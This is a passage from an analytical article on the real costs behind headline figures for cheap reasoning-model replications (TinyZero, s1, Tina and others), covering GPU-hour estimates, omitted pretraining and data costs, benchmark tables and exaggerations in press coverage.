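R1-Zero learned from about twenty times as many answers as TinyZero. Its limit on answer length was at least 32 times the 1,024 tokens allowed for a Countdown attempt. Each token also cost more to produce, because V3 uses about twelve times as many parameters per token as the small Qwen model. Easy puzzles with short answers made the TinyZero experiment cheap, which is why the group chose them.

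The $30 final-run cost also leaves out less than Sky-T1's $450 did, because the puzzles and the checking program cost practically nothing. The biggest omission is the pretrained model. Nina Singer, a machine-learning scientist at the consultancy OneSix, told CNBC that Alibaba had invested millions in training Qwen before giving it away.

### The other runs

The XYZ Labs newsletter article *Berkeley Researchers Replicate DeepSeek R1's Core Tech for Just $30* put the cost of "the entire project" at less than $30. That is very unlikely, given the Berkeley group's own list of experiments. Besides the 3-billion-parameter model, the group trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, as well as an instruction-tuned version of the 3-billion-parameter model to compare with the base model.

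The team tried three training algorithms: PPO, DeepSeek's group method, and PRIME, which also estimates rewards for the steps within an answer. According to XYZ Labs, all three gave similar results. If so, the approach doesn't depend on DeepSeek's algorithm.

In another experiment, XYZ Labs reported that models trained on multiplication learned to split a product into easier parts. For 34 × 27, that would mean adding 34 × 20 = 680 and 34 × 7 = 238 to get 918. On Countdown, the models had learned to try combinations and check them. The models learned methods suited to each task, which is a reason to doubt that practice at Countdown would make a model better at, say, geometry.

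The listed variations would have taken at least eight runs, one each for four sizes of base model, one instruction-tuned model, two more algorithms and one more task. At $30 each, eight runs would have cost about $240. This is a rough guess, because the smaller models need a single GPU and the largest would have cost more than $30. It also assumes no run failed or needed repeating.

Pan and colleagues write that the 0.5-billion-parameter model, one of the cheapest to train, "fails to learn reasoning". XYZ Labs reported that it managed only basic guessing, while models with 1.5 billion parameters or more learned to solve problems. All of these models belong to the Qwen2.5 series, so size is the most likely explanation. The method apparently doesn't work at all below some size.

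### Same training, different starting model

Size was not the only requirement. In March 2025 Gandhi and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, reported on giving the same training to two base models of about the same size, Qwen2.5-3B, which was behind TinyZero's headline figure, and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both on Countdown puzzles, half with three starting numbers and half with four, under the settings described above.

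The two models started with similarly low scores and cost the same to train. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and by the end it solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles, while Llama solved about 30 per cent.

To find out why, the researchers looked for four habits in the models' working:

- **Verification:** checking a result against the target.
- **Backtracking:** dropping an approach that is failing and trying another.
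- **Subgoal setting:** breaking the problem into smaller steps.
- **Backward chaining:** starting from the target and working back to the numbers.

They had GPT-4o-mini count how often each habit appeared. Even before the training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama did, and more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the model already shows it in some successful attempts, and Llama rarely backtracked or checked anything.

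Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides their habits, so Gandhi and colleagues taught Llama the habits to test whether they caused the difference in scores. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model from Anthropic, to solve Countdown puzzles while showing particular habits, and fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of its solutions. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's score.

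Llama might instead have improved by writing longer answers or by learning from Claude's correct ones. When the researchers replaced the working with meaningless filler of the same length, Llama scored only 30 to 35 per cent, about the same as before. But when they used only solutions in which Claude showed the right habits and got the answer wrong, Llama did as well as it had with correct solutions. This second result is strong evidence that the habits themselves made the difference.

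The Countdown examples might have helped Llama only at Countdown, so the group also tried ordinary mathematical text. It selected web pages that showed the four habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with working and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on the resulting set of just 8.3 million tokens. After reinforcement learning, Llama again performed about as well as Qwen, while a version trained on a same-sized set that showed little sign of the habits improved only slightly.

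These results qualify the claim on TinyZero's code page that the model develops self-verification and search "all on its own". It had no teacher, but Qwen's pretraining had already supplied the beginnings of both skills, and the $30 paid for strengthening them. The same $30 spent on Llama would have produced a much weaker player. Llama caught up only with help from a stronger model, either Claude's solutions or text rewritten by the larger Qwen model, and that help would have added to the cost.

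The comparison covers two small models and one game, and Gandhi and colleagues expect other habits to help on other tasks. Even within Countdown, Qwen's habits changed during training. At first it wrote out comments on its attempts, for example that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Later it just tried one combination after another until it reached the target.

### How the claim grew

Pan's announcement on X was fairly precise: "We reproduced DeepSeek R1-Zero in the CountDown game, and it just works". Pan added that the group had validated the result only on Countdown, not in general reasoning. Much of the coverage left out one or both of these limits.

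Mindplex's headline, *TinyZero emulates DeepSeek for $30 on a specific task* (2025), limited the claim to one task. The Independent's, *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*, presented the game only as the means of copying DeepSeek's AI. The article's first sentence said that the researchers claimed to have reproduced DeepSeek's "viral AI chatbot". That chatbot ran on R1, which could answer questions of every kind, while Pan's group had reproduced the method behind R1-Zero on one kind of puzzle. Further down, the article quoted Pan's sentence about Countdown in full and reported that testing the model on general reasoning would take far more computing and cost much more than $30.

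XYZ Labs listed "Performance comparable to larger systems" among the project's achievements. It credited researchers at Berkeley at the start of its article but attributed the work to "a Chinese AI research company" at the end, apparently confusing Pan's group with DeepSeek.

Human Progress, which quoted the passage containing that mistake, exaggerated the most, writing that TinyZero had "achieved DeepSeek-level performance". There was no basis for this, because the project's page reports no scores on the mathematics, coding or science tests that DeepSeek used for R1. Human Progress also said that TinyZero learned by self-play, like AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. But TinyZero's version of Countdown is a single-player puzzle.

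It then worked out how many TinyZeros one DeepSeek would buy:

$5,000,000 ÷ $30 = 166,667

The division is correct, but it compares the costs of two different phases of training. The $5 million is roughly the cost of the GPU-hours DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, while the $30 is the cost of reinforcement learning on a model that somebody else had pretrained. Epoch AI complained at the time that public discussion of R1 often confused these two phases. The comparable DeepSeek figure, which was not yet public, is the $202,000 for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, about 6,700 times the $30.

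Including pretraining on both sides changes the result much more. *Puro-2B* puts the pretraining of Llama-3.2-3B at about $1.5 million. Even if Qwen's model cost only a quarter as much, R1-Zero and its base model would together cost about 15 times as much as TinyZero and its base model. None of these ratios compares models of equal ability, because R1-Zero can solve contest mathematics, while TinyZero has been shown to solve only simple arithmetic puzzles.

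### A demonstration that others could repeat

TinyZero showed that the method behind R1-Zero also works on a model small enough to train in an afternoon. This was useful in January 2025 because few university groups could afford to test DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero at anything like the original scale. With TinyZero, they could watch the same kind of behaviour appear for about $30, then change one setting and try again.

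Pan told CNBC that many people had visited the code page and repeated the experiments. The owner of one copy of that page describes it as their own reproduction on two A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The study by Gandhi and colleagues is the best evidence of the project's value, because it used TinyZero's code to find out something the original experiment had left unexplained. Gandhi told CNBC that "TinyZero was great", partly because it used Countdown, a task the Stanford researchers were already studying.

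Such demonstrations have since become cheaper. In November 2026, *PocketRL* (Du, 2026) reported training an already pretrained 7-billion-parameter model by the same general method for $4.71. The run took less than eight hours on one RTX 5090, a graphics card sold for home computers. Most of the saving came from reducing memory use, which often determines how many GPUs a run needs. PocketRL compresses the information used to update the model and uses one set of 16-bit weights for both training and writing answers, which together cut memory use by 84 per cent. Du reports that the run cost less than 9 per cent as much as training comparable models, which implies that those cost at least $52 each.

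## s1 and the $50 figure

On 31 January 2025, a week after TinyZero's code appeared, researchers at Stanford University, the University of Washington and two other organisations released a reasoning model called s1-32B. Like the Sky-T1 team, they used distillation and started from the same free student, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. But in *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted the simplest recipe that would work. They trained the student on only 1,000 questions, compared with NovaSky's 17,000, and took the reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They then made the finished model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Within a week, news sites were reporting that the model had cost less than $50.

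### One run, three prices

The training run made five passes over the 1,000 examples in batches of 16, which comes to 315 updates at about five seconds each. It took 26 minutes on 16 H100s:

16 × 26 ÷ 60 = 6.93 GPU-hours

Three different prices for those hours circulated, and each implies a different hourly rate:

- Under $50: up to about $7.20 per GPU-hour
- About $20: about $2.90 per GPU-hour
- About $6: about $0.87 per GPU-hour

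The $20 figure is the most reliable. It comes from Niklas Muennighoff, one of the paper's lead authors, who told TechCrunch that renting the necessary computing would cost about that much "today", according to an extract in Bailey (2025), *Researchers Created an Open Rival to OpenAI's o1 'Reasoning' Model*. The implied rate per GPU-hour is within a few cents of the $2.96 used to calculate Sky-T1's $450.

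The $50 figure also comes from TechCrunch. The wording was "under $50", which is consistent with the $20 figure but is a loose upper limit, more than twice the cost at Lambda's on-demand rate. Kowatek's *Researchers created an open rival to OpenAI's o1 'reasoning' model*, a repost of the TechCrunch article, credits the figure to the research paper. The paper gives the number of GPUs and the minutes but no price in dollars, and its list of revisions up to March 2025 doesn't mention removing one. Muennighoff told Mashable, in *Researchers created an AI reasoning model on par with OpenAI's o1*, that the cost was an estimate based on the running time and the number of H100s. The estimate must also have used an hourly rate, but none of the coverage gives that rate.

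The $6 figure began as a guess. In *s1*, a thread of notes on the paper, Kellogg wrote "so what, ~$6?" after giving the number of GPUs and minutes. Willison then repeated the figure in *S1*, describing a model fine-tuned "for just $6", though his headline had a question mark. The figure is too low because it implies a rate of 87 cents an hour per H100, less than half of what Lambda charged customers who reserved H100s for three years.

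The choice of hourly rate also distorts comparisons between projects. By the headline figures, s1 cost a ninth as much as Sky-T1. At the same hourly rate, s1 cost about $20.50 and Sky-T1 cost $450, so s1 cost about 1/22 as much. Most of that saving came from s1's smaller dataset, because its run processed about 5,000 examples, counting repeats, while Sky-T1's processed about 51,000.

### How 59,029 questions became 1,000

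The team selected the 1,000 examples from a collection of 59,029 questions, more than half of which came from NuminaMath, which NovaSky had also used. The collection had 16 sources, two of them new: 182 probability questions from Stanford's PhD qualifying exams, with handwritten solutions, and 23 brain-teasers like those trading firms ask in interviews.

The team sent every question to Gemini and saved the reasoning trace and the answer. It then cut the collection down in three stages:

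1. **Quality.** Errors in Gemini's service cost the team 4,913 questions. A search for formatting faults, such as references to missing images, removed another 2,535 and left 51,581.
2. **Difficulty.** Two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, attempted the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each attempt with the reference solution, and the team dropped every question that either model had answered correctly. That left 24,496.
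3. **Diversity.** Claude sorted the questions by subject. A program then repeatedly chose a subject at random and drew one question from it, favouring those with long traces. Within a subject, the question with the longest trace was twice as likely to come up as the one with the second longest, and so on down the list.

The team took 384 of the final 1,000 questions more directly from sources it already trusted. These included past AIME questions that Gemini had answered correctly. The finished set is mostly mathematics and science, although Willison found 15 cryptic crossword clues in it.

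The paper doesn't count the model calls that all this took, but its figures allow an estimate:

| Step | Model | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Writing traces | Gemini | 59,029 |
| Attempting the questions | Two Qwen models | 103,162 |
| Grading the attempts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 103,162 |
| Sorting by subject | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24,496 |
| **Total** | | **289,849** |

That is about 290 calls per example in the final set. The estimate assumes that each step covered only the questions that remained after the previous step. If every step covered the whole collection, the total would be about 354,000 calls. Neither total includes the grading of Gemini's own answers, which the selection program also used.

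Gemini's traces averaged 3,600 tokens, so the full collection held about 212 million tokens. At the launch price of DeepSeek's R1, $2.20 per million output tokens, that much output would cost about $470, or 23 times the price of the training run. Muennighoff and colleagues don't say what they paid. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was an experimental model, and if Google offered it free, Google bore the cost of the traces.

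Claude accounted for about 128,000 calls. At an illustrative cost of half a cent each, they would add $640. The Qwen models were free to download, but their 103,000 attempts still required GPUs.

The s1 team made one real saving by keeping wrong solutions, which NovaSky had thrown away. It cared more about teaching the student model to reason than about teaching it the answers. When the team later had a newer Claude model grade the final set, only 53.6 per cent of the traces were correct. This may not be a serious flaw, since Llama had also learned well from wrong solutions in the Countdown experiments.

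### What the selection was worth

To find out whether the selection mattered, the team trained the same student on four other sets. One was a random 1,000 from the examples that had passed the quality checks. Another was 1,000 spread evenly over the subjects with no regard to difficulty, and a third was the 1,000 with the longest traces. The last was the whole collection. These are the percentage scores:

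| Training set | AIME 2024 | Math500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Random 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| Diverse 1,000 | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| Longest 1,000 | 33.3 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

The model trained on the selected set solved 15 of the 30 AIME questions, compared with 11 for the random set and 8 for the diverse set. The paper reports that the student model also solved 8 before any training. All five models scored within three points of each other on Math500, and the model trained on the longest traces did best on GPQA-Diamond. The case for the selection therefore depends mainly on one 30-question test, for which the paper reports wide confidence intervals.

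But AIME was also where s1's lead over o1-preview was largest. o1-preview scored 44.6 per cent, according to the paper. A team that spent the same $20 training on a random 1,000 examples would have had a model that scored 36.7 per cent, too low to support a claim of beating OpenAI's model on the test.

Training on all 59,000 examples instead of the selected ones took 394 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,170 at Sky-T1's rate, and the resulting model solved one more AIME question than s1 did. The selection therefore saved more than $1,100 on the final run with little loss of accuracy. It saved nothing on the traces, because the selection depended on the length of Gemini's trace for each question, and the team had to generate them all either way.

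The comparison itself was expensive. The paper gives 7 GPU-hours for the selected set, and the three other small sets should have taken about as long:

394 + (4 × 7) = 422 GPU-hours

That is about 60 times the GPU time of the run in the headlines, and would cost about $1,250 to rent. The paper's appendices mention at least five more trained models. For one, the team cut the training examples off at 4,096 tokens, which truncated 74 per cent of them. Because its examples often lacked endings, the model produced overlong answers, using about three times as many tokens as s1 on AIME questions and scoring only 30 per cent. The team trained two others to keep to a stated number of tokens or steps, but neither did so reliably. The fourth was trained with step instructions on an earlier version of the data, and the fifth was an earlier version of s1. At 7 GPU-hours each, these five would bring the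 total to 457 GPU-hours, or about $1,350.

At the rough Gemini and Claude prices above, the project would have cost about $2,500, 50 times the headline figure, excluding the Qwen attempts, the testing and anyone's time. The $20, like Sky-T1's $450, is an estimate of market value, because the team did part of the work on Marlowe, a Stanford-funded GPU cluster.

As with Sky-T1, anyone who downloads the published examples can skip most of these costs and repeat the final run for about $20.

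### Budget forcing

The second half of the recipe, which the team calls budget forcing, needs no training. When a reasoning model finishes thinking, it normally writes a special marker and then gives its answer. To shorten the thinking, the software inserts the marker once the model reaches a limit. To lengthen it, the software blocks the marker and adds "Wait" to the trace, and the model continues from there.

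In the paper's example, s1 counts two r's in "raspberry" and starts to end its reasoning. After "Wait" is added, it rechecks the word and corrects the count to three. Willison pointed out that Theia Vogel had described the same trick a few weeks earlier.

Budget forcing raised s1's AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7 per cent, which is two more questions. The choice of word seemed to matter only slightly. Blocking the marker twice and adding "Wait" raised the score to 53.3, one more question, while adding "Hmm", "Alternatively" or nothing left it at 50.0. The gains had levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into a loop.

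The paper presents a graph in which accuracy rises with thinking time, as OpenAI had shown for o1, and calls this the first open reproduction of that behaviour. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested the two halves of budget forcing separately and found that most of the rise came from cutting the thinking short. A model that has to answer before it has finished gets more questions wrong, so accuracy rises as the limit is loosened. Wu found the same rise in the plain Qwen student, which had never trained on a reasoning trace. The rise is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to use extra time well.

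Lengthening the model's reasoning gave inconsistent results. Wu found that s1's accuracy rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth, as the model switched between a right and a wrong answer to the same problem. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model averaged 77.8 per cent on AIME with no "Wait", one or two. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which "Wait" to stop at. Budget forcing adds nothing to the cost of training, but every "Wait" adds tokens that the user pays for, often without changing the answer.

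### What the model scored

The paper compares s1 with the following models, again in percentages:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Math500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (student before training) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 without budget forcing | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (teacher) | 60.0 | – | – |
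| R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

(The second row differs slightly from the selected set's scores in the previous table. In those tests the team capped the thinking at about 30,000 tokens, so that a model caught in a loop still had to answer.)

According to the paper's summary, s1 beat o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27 per cent. That figure is relative. s1 scored 56.7 per cent and o1-preview 44.6, a gap of 12 percentage points. s1 led on AIME even without budget forcing. In science it trailed o1-preview by about 14 points, much as Sky-T1 had, and the full o1 beat s1 on all three tests.

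The row with budget forcing is also a little flattering. In the paper's appendix, adding "Wait" twice gave 53.3, 93.0 and 59.6 per cent on the three tests, and adding it four times gave 56.7, 92.2 and 58.6. Neither setting produced all three scores in the table.

On AIME, s1 came within one question of its teacher, Gemini. The team typed the 30 questions into Google's website by hand to get Gemini's score, because the programming interface kept returning an error. They did not test Gemini on the two larger tests. Muennighoff and colleagues think s1 gained so much from so few examples partly because Qwen had already learned to reason during pretraining.

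With a stronger teacher and about 800 times as many examples, DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size solved roughly five more AIME questions than s1. But the size of this gap is uncertain. An appendix that the s1 team added in March lists DeepSeek's model at 58.3 per cent on AIME 2024, barely ahead of s1, while Wu's tests put it well ahead.

The clearest evidence of what the teacher contributed is s1.1, which came out a week after s1. The team kept the same 1,000 questions, replaced Gemini's traces with R1's, and repeated the training. Without budget forcing, the AIME 2024 score rose from 50.0 to 56.7 per cent. On the 2025 examination, which is a better test because it came out after the first s1, the score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, or from 8 questions to 15. Adding "Wait" once or twice made no difference to either of s1.1's scores. Traces from Claude 3.7 gave worse results than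 R1's. Since the questions and training procedure were unchanged, the improvement came from R1's traces, and the $50 doesn't cover the traces.

### Google's terms

The Verge's *Researchers trained an OpenAI rival in half an hour* noted that Google's terms of service forbid customers to use Gemini's API to "develop models that compete with" Google's own. Gizmodo's *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50* said that the ban technically covered s1, but that Google could expect little sympathy, since companies had trained the major chatbots on other people's writing without asking.

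It is debatable whether a free research model competes with Google's products. A company that wanted to sell a model made this way would have more reason to worry, and might not be able to use the $20 recipe no matter what it paid. s1.1 reduces the problem because its training examples contain R1's reasoning instead of Gemini's, but the team had still used the length of Gemini's traces to help choose the 1,000 questions.

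### The coverage

SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI's o1-preview* (2025) gave two of the three prices, $50 in the headline and $20 in the text. It said the model took about $20 worth of hardware "to develop", but Muennighoff's figure was an estimate of the cost of renting the hardware for one run. The article also said that s1 could outperform o1 on some tasks at a lower cost, but the model s1 had beaten was o1-preview.

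The TechCrunch article, as reproduced by Kowatek, said that s1 performed similarly to o1 and R1 on tests of mathematics and coding. Mashable made the same comparison, including on coding. The s1 paper reports no coding test for s1. On AIME 2024, it reports a score of 56.7 per cent for s1, compared with 74.4 for o1 and 79.8 for R1.

Windows Central compared the $50 with OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project, which some investors had questioned because of DeepSeek's success. The two sums are hardly comparable, because Stargate is a plan to build data centres, which can train many models and serve many users. Muennighoff had given a lower estimate than $50, but in March the title of a podcast interview with him, TWIML AI's *Inside s1* (2025), still gave the cost as "Under $50 to Train". That wording does at least limit the claim to training.

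Other reporters saw the figure's limits straight away. TechSpot explained that training a reasoning model from scratch costs millions and that the s1 team had fine-tuned an existing model. Gizmodo's headline specified that the $50 was for computing, and the line beneath it began, "It's cheap to copy already built models from their outputs". It went on to say that training models that push the boundaries was probably still expensive. The article added that nobody should expect to train even a small model from scratch for $50, because s1 had relied on the training that went into Gemini.

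The results support Gizmodo's reading. s1 came close to Gemini's AIME score but didn't pass it. The biggest improvement the team later reported came from switching to R1, a stronger teacher that had cost DeepSeek millions of dollars to train.

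## Tina and the $9 figure

Outsiders have to estimate what the Sky-T1, TinyZero and s1 teams spent beyond the final run. In April 2025, *Tina*, a paper by Wang, Asilis and colleagues at the University of Southern California, reported an even lower cost of $9 for its best small reasoning model, including testing. The paper also has a table listing the cost of every experiment it describes, which comes to $526 in total.

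Tina is a family of 1.5-billion-parameter models. The team started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had already taught to reason by training it on R1's reasoning traces. They then trained it on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, using DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

### Training a small part of a small model

A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product acts as a correction:

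output = W × input + A × B × input

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. At a rank of 32, the Tina team's usual setting, A is 1,000 by 32 and B is 32 by 1,000, so training adjusts only 64,000 numbers, or 6.4 per cent as many. The share is smaller for a whole model. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.7 million trainable numbers, about 0.5 per cent of the total, for LoRA at the same rank on another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

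LoRA mainly saves memory, because it adjusts fewer numbers and training software keeps several extra values for each number it adjusts. It does little to reduce the cost of generating the attempts, since the whole model still has to run for every token.

Reinforcement learning often runs on three or more GPUs, with one reserved for generating the model's attempts at problems. The Tina team generated the attempts and trained the model on the same two Nvidia L40S chips, which rented for about $1 an hour each. The model made four attempts at each problem, each limited to 3,584 tokens. The team took most of its settings from two earlier open projects, Open-R1 and Open-RS, to avoid paying to search for its own.

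The best run used 7,000 problems from Open-RS and took 875 steps. Training cost $14, which at $1 per GPU-hour implies seven hours on the two chips, or about half a minute per step.

### From $9 to $526

The paper gives several totals for the same project:

| What the total covers | Training | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint of the best run | $8 | $1 | $9 |
| The whole of the best run | $14 | $17 | $31 |
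| The five main runs | $213 | $62 | $275 |
| Every experiment in the paper | $396 | $130 | $526 |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Each of the five main runs started from the same model as an existing reasoning model and trained on the same problems, so the team could compare LoRA with ordinary training. Ten more runs varied the data, the learning rate, the rank or the algorithm. The $526 also includes $6 for retesting the rival models under the same conditions.

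Testing made up a quarter of the total. Testing one checkpoint on all six benchmarks took about an hour on one GPU, so it cost about $1. In the best run, the team tested 17 checkpoints, and this testing cost more than the training.

### Pricing only the best checkpoint

The $9 pays for training up to step 450 and for one round of tests. But at step 450 nobody could have known that this was the place to stop. The team found out by testing the earlier checkpoints, finishing the run and testing the later ones:

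$14 + (17 × $1) = $31

Even $31 would have been enough only if the team had known in advance which run would turn out best. The team learned that by doing the other runs, so $275 is a better estimate of what it cost to find the model among the five main runs. The $9 figure is the cost for somebody who already knows which data to use and when to stop training.

That person might still not get the same model. Scores jumped about from one checkpoint to the next:

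| Checkpoint | AIME 2024 questions solved, out of 30 | Average over six benchmarks, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7 | 41.2 |
| Step 400 | 8 | 43.6 |
| Step 450 | 13 | 50.6 |
| Step 500 | 6 | 43.1 |

The 17 checkpoints had a mean score of 46.0 per cent, so training added about 5 points on average to the starting model's 41.2. The chosen checkpoint scored 50.6, a gain of about 9 points. The paper's claim of an improvement of more than 20 per cent is relative, since 50.6 is 23 per cent more than 41.2. Because the team chose the checkpoint using the same tests whose results it reported, some of the extra 4 or 5 points is probably luck. Choosing it on a separate set of problems would have given a fairer score.

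Wang and colleagues offer a possible way to find a good stopping point cheaply. During training, the model also earned a reward for putting its answers in the right format. In most runs, this reward peaked or became unstable at about the time the answers were shortest, and the best checkpoint came around then or just before. If the pattern is reliable, a team could watch for the turning point and test only a few checkpoints. But the researchers noticed it after testing them all, and they have not shown that it would have picked out step 450 in advance.

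*Tina* discloses this choice in an appendix, which explains what the $9 covers, gives the $14 and $31 alternatives, and says the team emphasises the $9 because it represents the efficient path to the best model. The original abstract also describes the $9 as a "post-training and evaluation cost", but the abstract for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, says only "$9 USD cost".

### What even $526 omits

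As with Sky-T1 and s1, the dollar amounts are market prices, because the university's computing centre supplied the GPUs. They exclude the six authors' time and any runs the paper doesn't describe.

Other teams had also prepared the data, which the Tina team could download. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, the paper behind Open-RS, Dang and Ngo (2025) describe how they chose the 7,000 problems. They used several language models to remove questions that were too easy or badly formed, then took 3,000 from the s1 team's collection of 59,029 and 4,000 from the data for another model, DeepScaleR. They chose this mixture after a first experiment with harder problems, in which the model improved for 100 steps and then began writing unreadable text.

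The largest omission from the $9 figure is the starting model. DeepSeek made it, along with several other small models based on Qwen and Llama, by fine-tuning on the roughly 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1. It did no reinforcement learning afterwards. About three-quarters of the examples were reasoning problems, with solutions chosen by rejection sampling. The rest covered tasks such as writing and answering factual questions.

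Fine-tuning a student this small was probably cheap. One pass over the 4.3 billion tokens takes about 6 × 1.5 billion × 4.3 billion operations, or 3.9 × 10¹⁹. If the chips ran as efficiently as they did for V3, that would take about 31 GPU-hours, or $62 at DeepSeek's rate. The examples cost much more. DeepSeek put the cost of creating them at $10,000, and buying that many tokens from R1 at its launch price would have cost about $9,500. Both figures are more than a thousand times Tina's $9, and neither includes the cost of training R1. DeepSeek used the examples for several models, so only part of their cost belongs to this one.

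*Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists AIME 2024 scores of 6.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model that DeepSeek started from, and 28.5 per cent for the distilled version. The 17 checkpoints of Tina's best run averaged 32.5 per cent, so most of the improvement between the plain Qwen model and a typical Tina checkpoint came from the distillation, before the Tina team spent anything.

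### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek tested whether a small model could have reached the same level without a teacher. It took Qwen's base model with 32 billion parameters and trained it by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science. It then compared the result, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, with a model of the same size that had learned from R1's traces. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these percentage scores:

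| Model | AIME 2024 | Math500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The model trained without a teacher did about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, the teacher behind Sky-T1, so the method worked. But the distilled model was far ahead on AIME and on code. For anyone who can download R1, copying its traces is clearly the better way to train a model of this size. Reinforcement learning is still necessary because somebody has to train the teacher first, and DeepSeek wrote that going further might still require stronger base models and reinforcement learning on a larger scale.

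*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) suggests one reason for the gap. It compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model by giving each many attempts at every problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The distilled version solved consistently more problems than the original, which indicates that it had learned new ways of reasoning from R1, but the version trained with reinforcement learning stayed within what the original could already do. If the same holds at 1.5 billion parameters, Tina's training mostly made the model more consistent at what it had already learned from R1.

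### What the 260-fold saving compares

The abstract describes the $9 as "an estimated 260x cost reduction". Wang and colleagues don't show the division, but their appendix says that the comparison uses the training costs of complete runs and that the figures for other models come from the Open-RS paper. In that paper, Dang and Ngo priced DeepScaleR at $3,629, for 240 hours on eight A100s. This gives:

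- $3,629 ÷ $14 = 259
- $3,629 ÷ $9 = 403

The 260 therefore almost certainly belongs with the full run's $14 cost, though the abstract attaches it to the $9. Here the mismatch makes the saving look smaller.

DeepScaleR's developers, Luo, Tan and colleagues, reported a different price: $4,500 for 3,800 A100-hours. That is twice as many hours as Dang and Ngo assumed, at a lower hourly rate. With the $4,500 figure, the reduction would be 321-fold.

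The two runs differed in much more than the use of LoRA. DeepScaleR trained on about 40,000 problems, made 16 attempts at each and eventually allowed up to 24,000 tokens for a problem and its answer. Tina's best run used 7,000 problems, four attempts at each and much shorter answers. The Tina team also trained a model on DeepScaleR's problems, which makes a closer comparison. That run cost $84 to train, a 43-fold or 54-fold reduction depending on which DeepScaleR price is right. Its best checkpoint averaged 48.4 per cent in the team's tests, against 48.7 for DeepScaleR.

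Open-RS is an even closer comparison, because its second model used the same 7,000 problems and the same limit on answer length as Tina's best run, but ordinary training instead of LoRA. Dang and Ngo put the cost of a run at $42, three times Tina's $14. Their model also made six attempts at each problem, while Tina made four, which could account for a factor of 1.5. LoRA and the choice of GPU together probably cut the cost by a factor of about two. Most of the 260-fold reduction came from doing less training.

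All these models began with the same distilled Qwen model, so leaving out its cost doesn't distort the comparison between them, though it would distort a comparison with R1 or o1.

### Other models priced in the same way

By the end of 2025 this was a common way to price a reasoning model. Confucius3-Math came from NetEase Youdao, a Chinese education company, and VibeThinker-1.5B from the social-media company Sina Weibo. ReasonMaxxer, a training method published in May 2026, shares two authors with Tina. Each price in the table covers computing for post-training only:

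| Model or method | Starting model | GPU-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonMaxxer | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | about 2 (RTX Pro 6000) | $4 |
| Tina, best run in full | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14 (L40S) | $14 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,800 (A100) | $4,500 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 3,900 (H800) | $7,800 |
| Confucius3-Math | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 13,109 (H800) | $26,000 |

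Luo and colleagues, who developed DeepScaleR, estimated that repeating R1's reinforcement learning directly would have taken at least 70,000 A100-hours, even on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At their hourly rate, that is about $83,000. They reduced the time to 3,800 hours by starting from the distilled model and by training on short answers first, then raising the length limit in stages. The estimate doesn't separate the savings from these two methods.

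Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) are the most explicit about what a teacher model costs. In *Confucius3-Math*, their paper on a model for Chinese school mathematics, they warn that distillation "may involve hidden costs", especially if the teacher is powerful or has to respond to the student's work throughout training. Using R1 this way would take at least one extra server of eight H800s. Their training could fit on one such server, so running a second for the same time would double the $26,000 cost.

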